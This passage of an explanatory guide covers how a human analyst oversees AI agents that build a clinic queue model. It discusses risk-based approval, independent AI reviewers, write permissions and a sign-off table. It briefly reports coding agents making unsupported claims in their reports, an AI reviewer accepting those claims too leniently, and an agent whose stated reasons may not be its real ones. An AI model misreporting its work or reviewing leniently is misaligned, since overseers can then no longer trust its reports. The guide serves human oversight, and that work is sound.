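The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to review all the code again after every fix, in case the agent had changed something else. With version control, the analyst can read only the changed lines, then rerun the tests and reconsider any choice the change affects.

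### Spending attention where errors cost most

Not every model needs all six steps in full. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people can't approve every action during a long run. Analysts can apply the same principle to models by considering the decision each one supports.

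For example, the clinic might borrow a nurse for four weeks and measure the waits. If the model is wrong, the manager will find out with little harm done, so steps 1 and 2 and a quick run of the tests may be enough. A permanent contract is much harder to reverse and justifies the full review. If the manager first uses the model for the trial and later for the contract, the analyst has to complete the steps she skipped.

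The reviewer should spend most of her time on choices that could reverse the advice, such as the spread assumed for visit lengths. Deleting the original appointment book also deserves attention, even if it might not affect the present result, because nobody could undo it. Ideally, the scaffold would stop the agent and ask a person before the deletion.

The *Singapore Consensus* also suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. But people judge an agent's reliability partly from their own reviews. If they catch only half of its errors, an agent that gets 20 models in 100 wrong will appear to get only 10 wrong. The clinic should therefore review a few randomly chosen low-stakes models in full before it reduces the checks on the rest.

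### When a second AI reviewer helps

Another agent can read every log entry and line of code, which the analyst may not have time to do. It is most useful for questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether the tests ran on the final version or whether a unit changes between two files.

Zhao and colleagues tested an AI "manager" that checked other agents' work. The agents had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records, and the manager told them what was missing. After one audit, completion rose from 44 to 78 per cent for agents running on one small language model and from 92 to 98 per cent for those on the largest. The score measured only whether the files existed, so the experiment doesn't show that the manager could find errors inside them.

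An AI reviewer is less useful for questions about the clinic itself. It may flag that the model has no lunch break, but it can't check whether the nurses take lunch in turns. It may also be too lenient, like the language model that accepted most of the unsupported claims in the study of coding agents' reports.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If the analyst and the AI each miss 40 per cent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, 16 per cent of errors (0.4 × 0.4) will get past both. If the AI misses exactly the errors that the analyst misses, 40 per cent will still get past both, and the second review will increase confidence in the work without catching any more errors.

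An AI reviewer can also share errors with the agent that built the model. *ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds physics simulations with separate agents for planning, coding, describing the resulting video and reviewing. Each agent has its own context and can write only to certain files, so the reviewer doesn't see the coding agent's conversation and can't rewrite its program. But the agents may run on the same language model, and a tendency that led the coding agent to make an error could also lead the reviewer to miss it.

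*ChronoAgentic* supplements the reviewing agent's judgment with ordinary software that scans the simulated movements for physical anomalies, such as an object that jumps in a single step or sinks steadily. The agent compares the results with the video description and a plan the user approved beforehand. Such checks give the same result whichever language model wrote the code.

For the clinic, the AI reviewer should run on a different language model, preferably from another company, and start in a new session. It needs the manager's request, the data, the specification file and its own working copy of the model. It should not receive the first agent's report or reasoning until it has recorded its own findings, and it should not have permission to edit the original model. For each finding, it should cite a line of code, a log entry or a test that the analyst can open herself.

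A more demanding check is to have the second agent build its own model from the request and the data, then compare the waits. In the welding study, a comparison like this exposed an error in the expert's model. If the clinic's two models disagree, the analyst knows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both agents may have used the exponential distribution by default.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review partly replaced human review. The clinic can prevent this by deciding in advance what a person must review. This should include the question, the important choices and any finding that the AI reviewer can't support with evidence.

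### Whether review cancels the time saved

People delegate modelling to save time, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that studying an agent's record uses up some of the time saved. Whether delegating still saves time overall depends on how long the model would take to build by hand and how often it has to be corrected.

Suppose that without an agent, an analyst would take 16 hours to build the clinic model and a colleague would take two hours to check it. With an agent, the analyst spends half an hour on the request and four hours on a full review, which takes longer than the colleague's check because nobody at the clinic knows the code. The clinic saves 13.5 hours.

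If the agent has to correct the model three times and the analyst repeats the full review each time, the total is 16.5 hours and the clinic saves 1.5. If she needs only an hour to check each correction, the total is 7.5 hours and the clinic saves 10.5. These times are invented, but they show why small, visible changes matter as much as the agent's speed.

The objection holds for some models. If the analyst could build a simple queue model in three hours, she should probably build it herself and have the agent build a second one for comparison. The objection also holds for teams in which agents produce models faster than anyone can check them. A manager who receives ten models a week and has time to review two should ask for fewer, or label the other eight as drafts that nobody may use for a decision.

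Skipping the review of an important model saves time at first, but any error would leave the clinic paying an unnecessary salary or patients waiting longer, and the clinic would probably not know why.

### What a sign-off should state

Like an approval in the log, a sign-off should be specific. It should identify the exact version and use of the model, and separate what a person checked from what only an AI checked and what nobody checked. This sign-off is for the corrected clinic model.

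| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and use | Specification file with hash 3f0d. For deciding whether to hire a permanent third nurse, and not for planning shifts |
| Result | Mean wait of about 14 minutes. Do not hire |
| Checked by the analyst | Request and model boundary; spread of visit lengths against `visits.csv`; tests and simulation rerun on this version; all 12 log entries that changed files, and 10 of the other 60 |
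| Confirmed by the manager | The clinic will keep training students. A flu outbreak made the four excluded weeks unusually busy |
| Checked only by an AI reviewer | Code that draws the charts; units in all files |
| Not checked | The other 50 log entries; whether the appointment book includes patients who arrive without an appointment; whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones |
| Valid until | Anyone changes the model, or arrivals rise by more than 4 per cent |
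| Responsible | The analyst for the review, the manager for the decision |

The entry on unchecked items gives the manager something to act on. She may know that a tenth of her patients arrive without an appointment, which would make the true wait much longer than 14 minutes. People will be most tempted to leave this entry out, because it makes the review look incomplete.

Even a detailed sign-off records only what the analyst did, and she may have looked at an error without noticing it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses a similar problem with the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. An organisation could complete a checklist, confirming, for example, that its overseers are trained and that the system has a stop button. Or it could test whether the overseers detect and correct wrong outputs.

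The clinic can run such a test easily. A colleague puts five errors into a copy of the model, such as removing Saturdays or counting lunch as busy time, and asks the analyst to review it. An AI could suggest the errors. Sun and colleagues did something similar for their benchmark, using an AI to draft changes to the meaning of code and having people check them. If the analyst finds three of the five errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The clinic should therefore repeat the test with other models and include the running total of errors planted and found in each sign-off.
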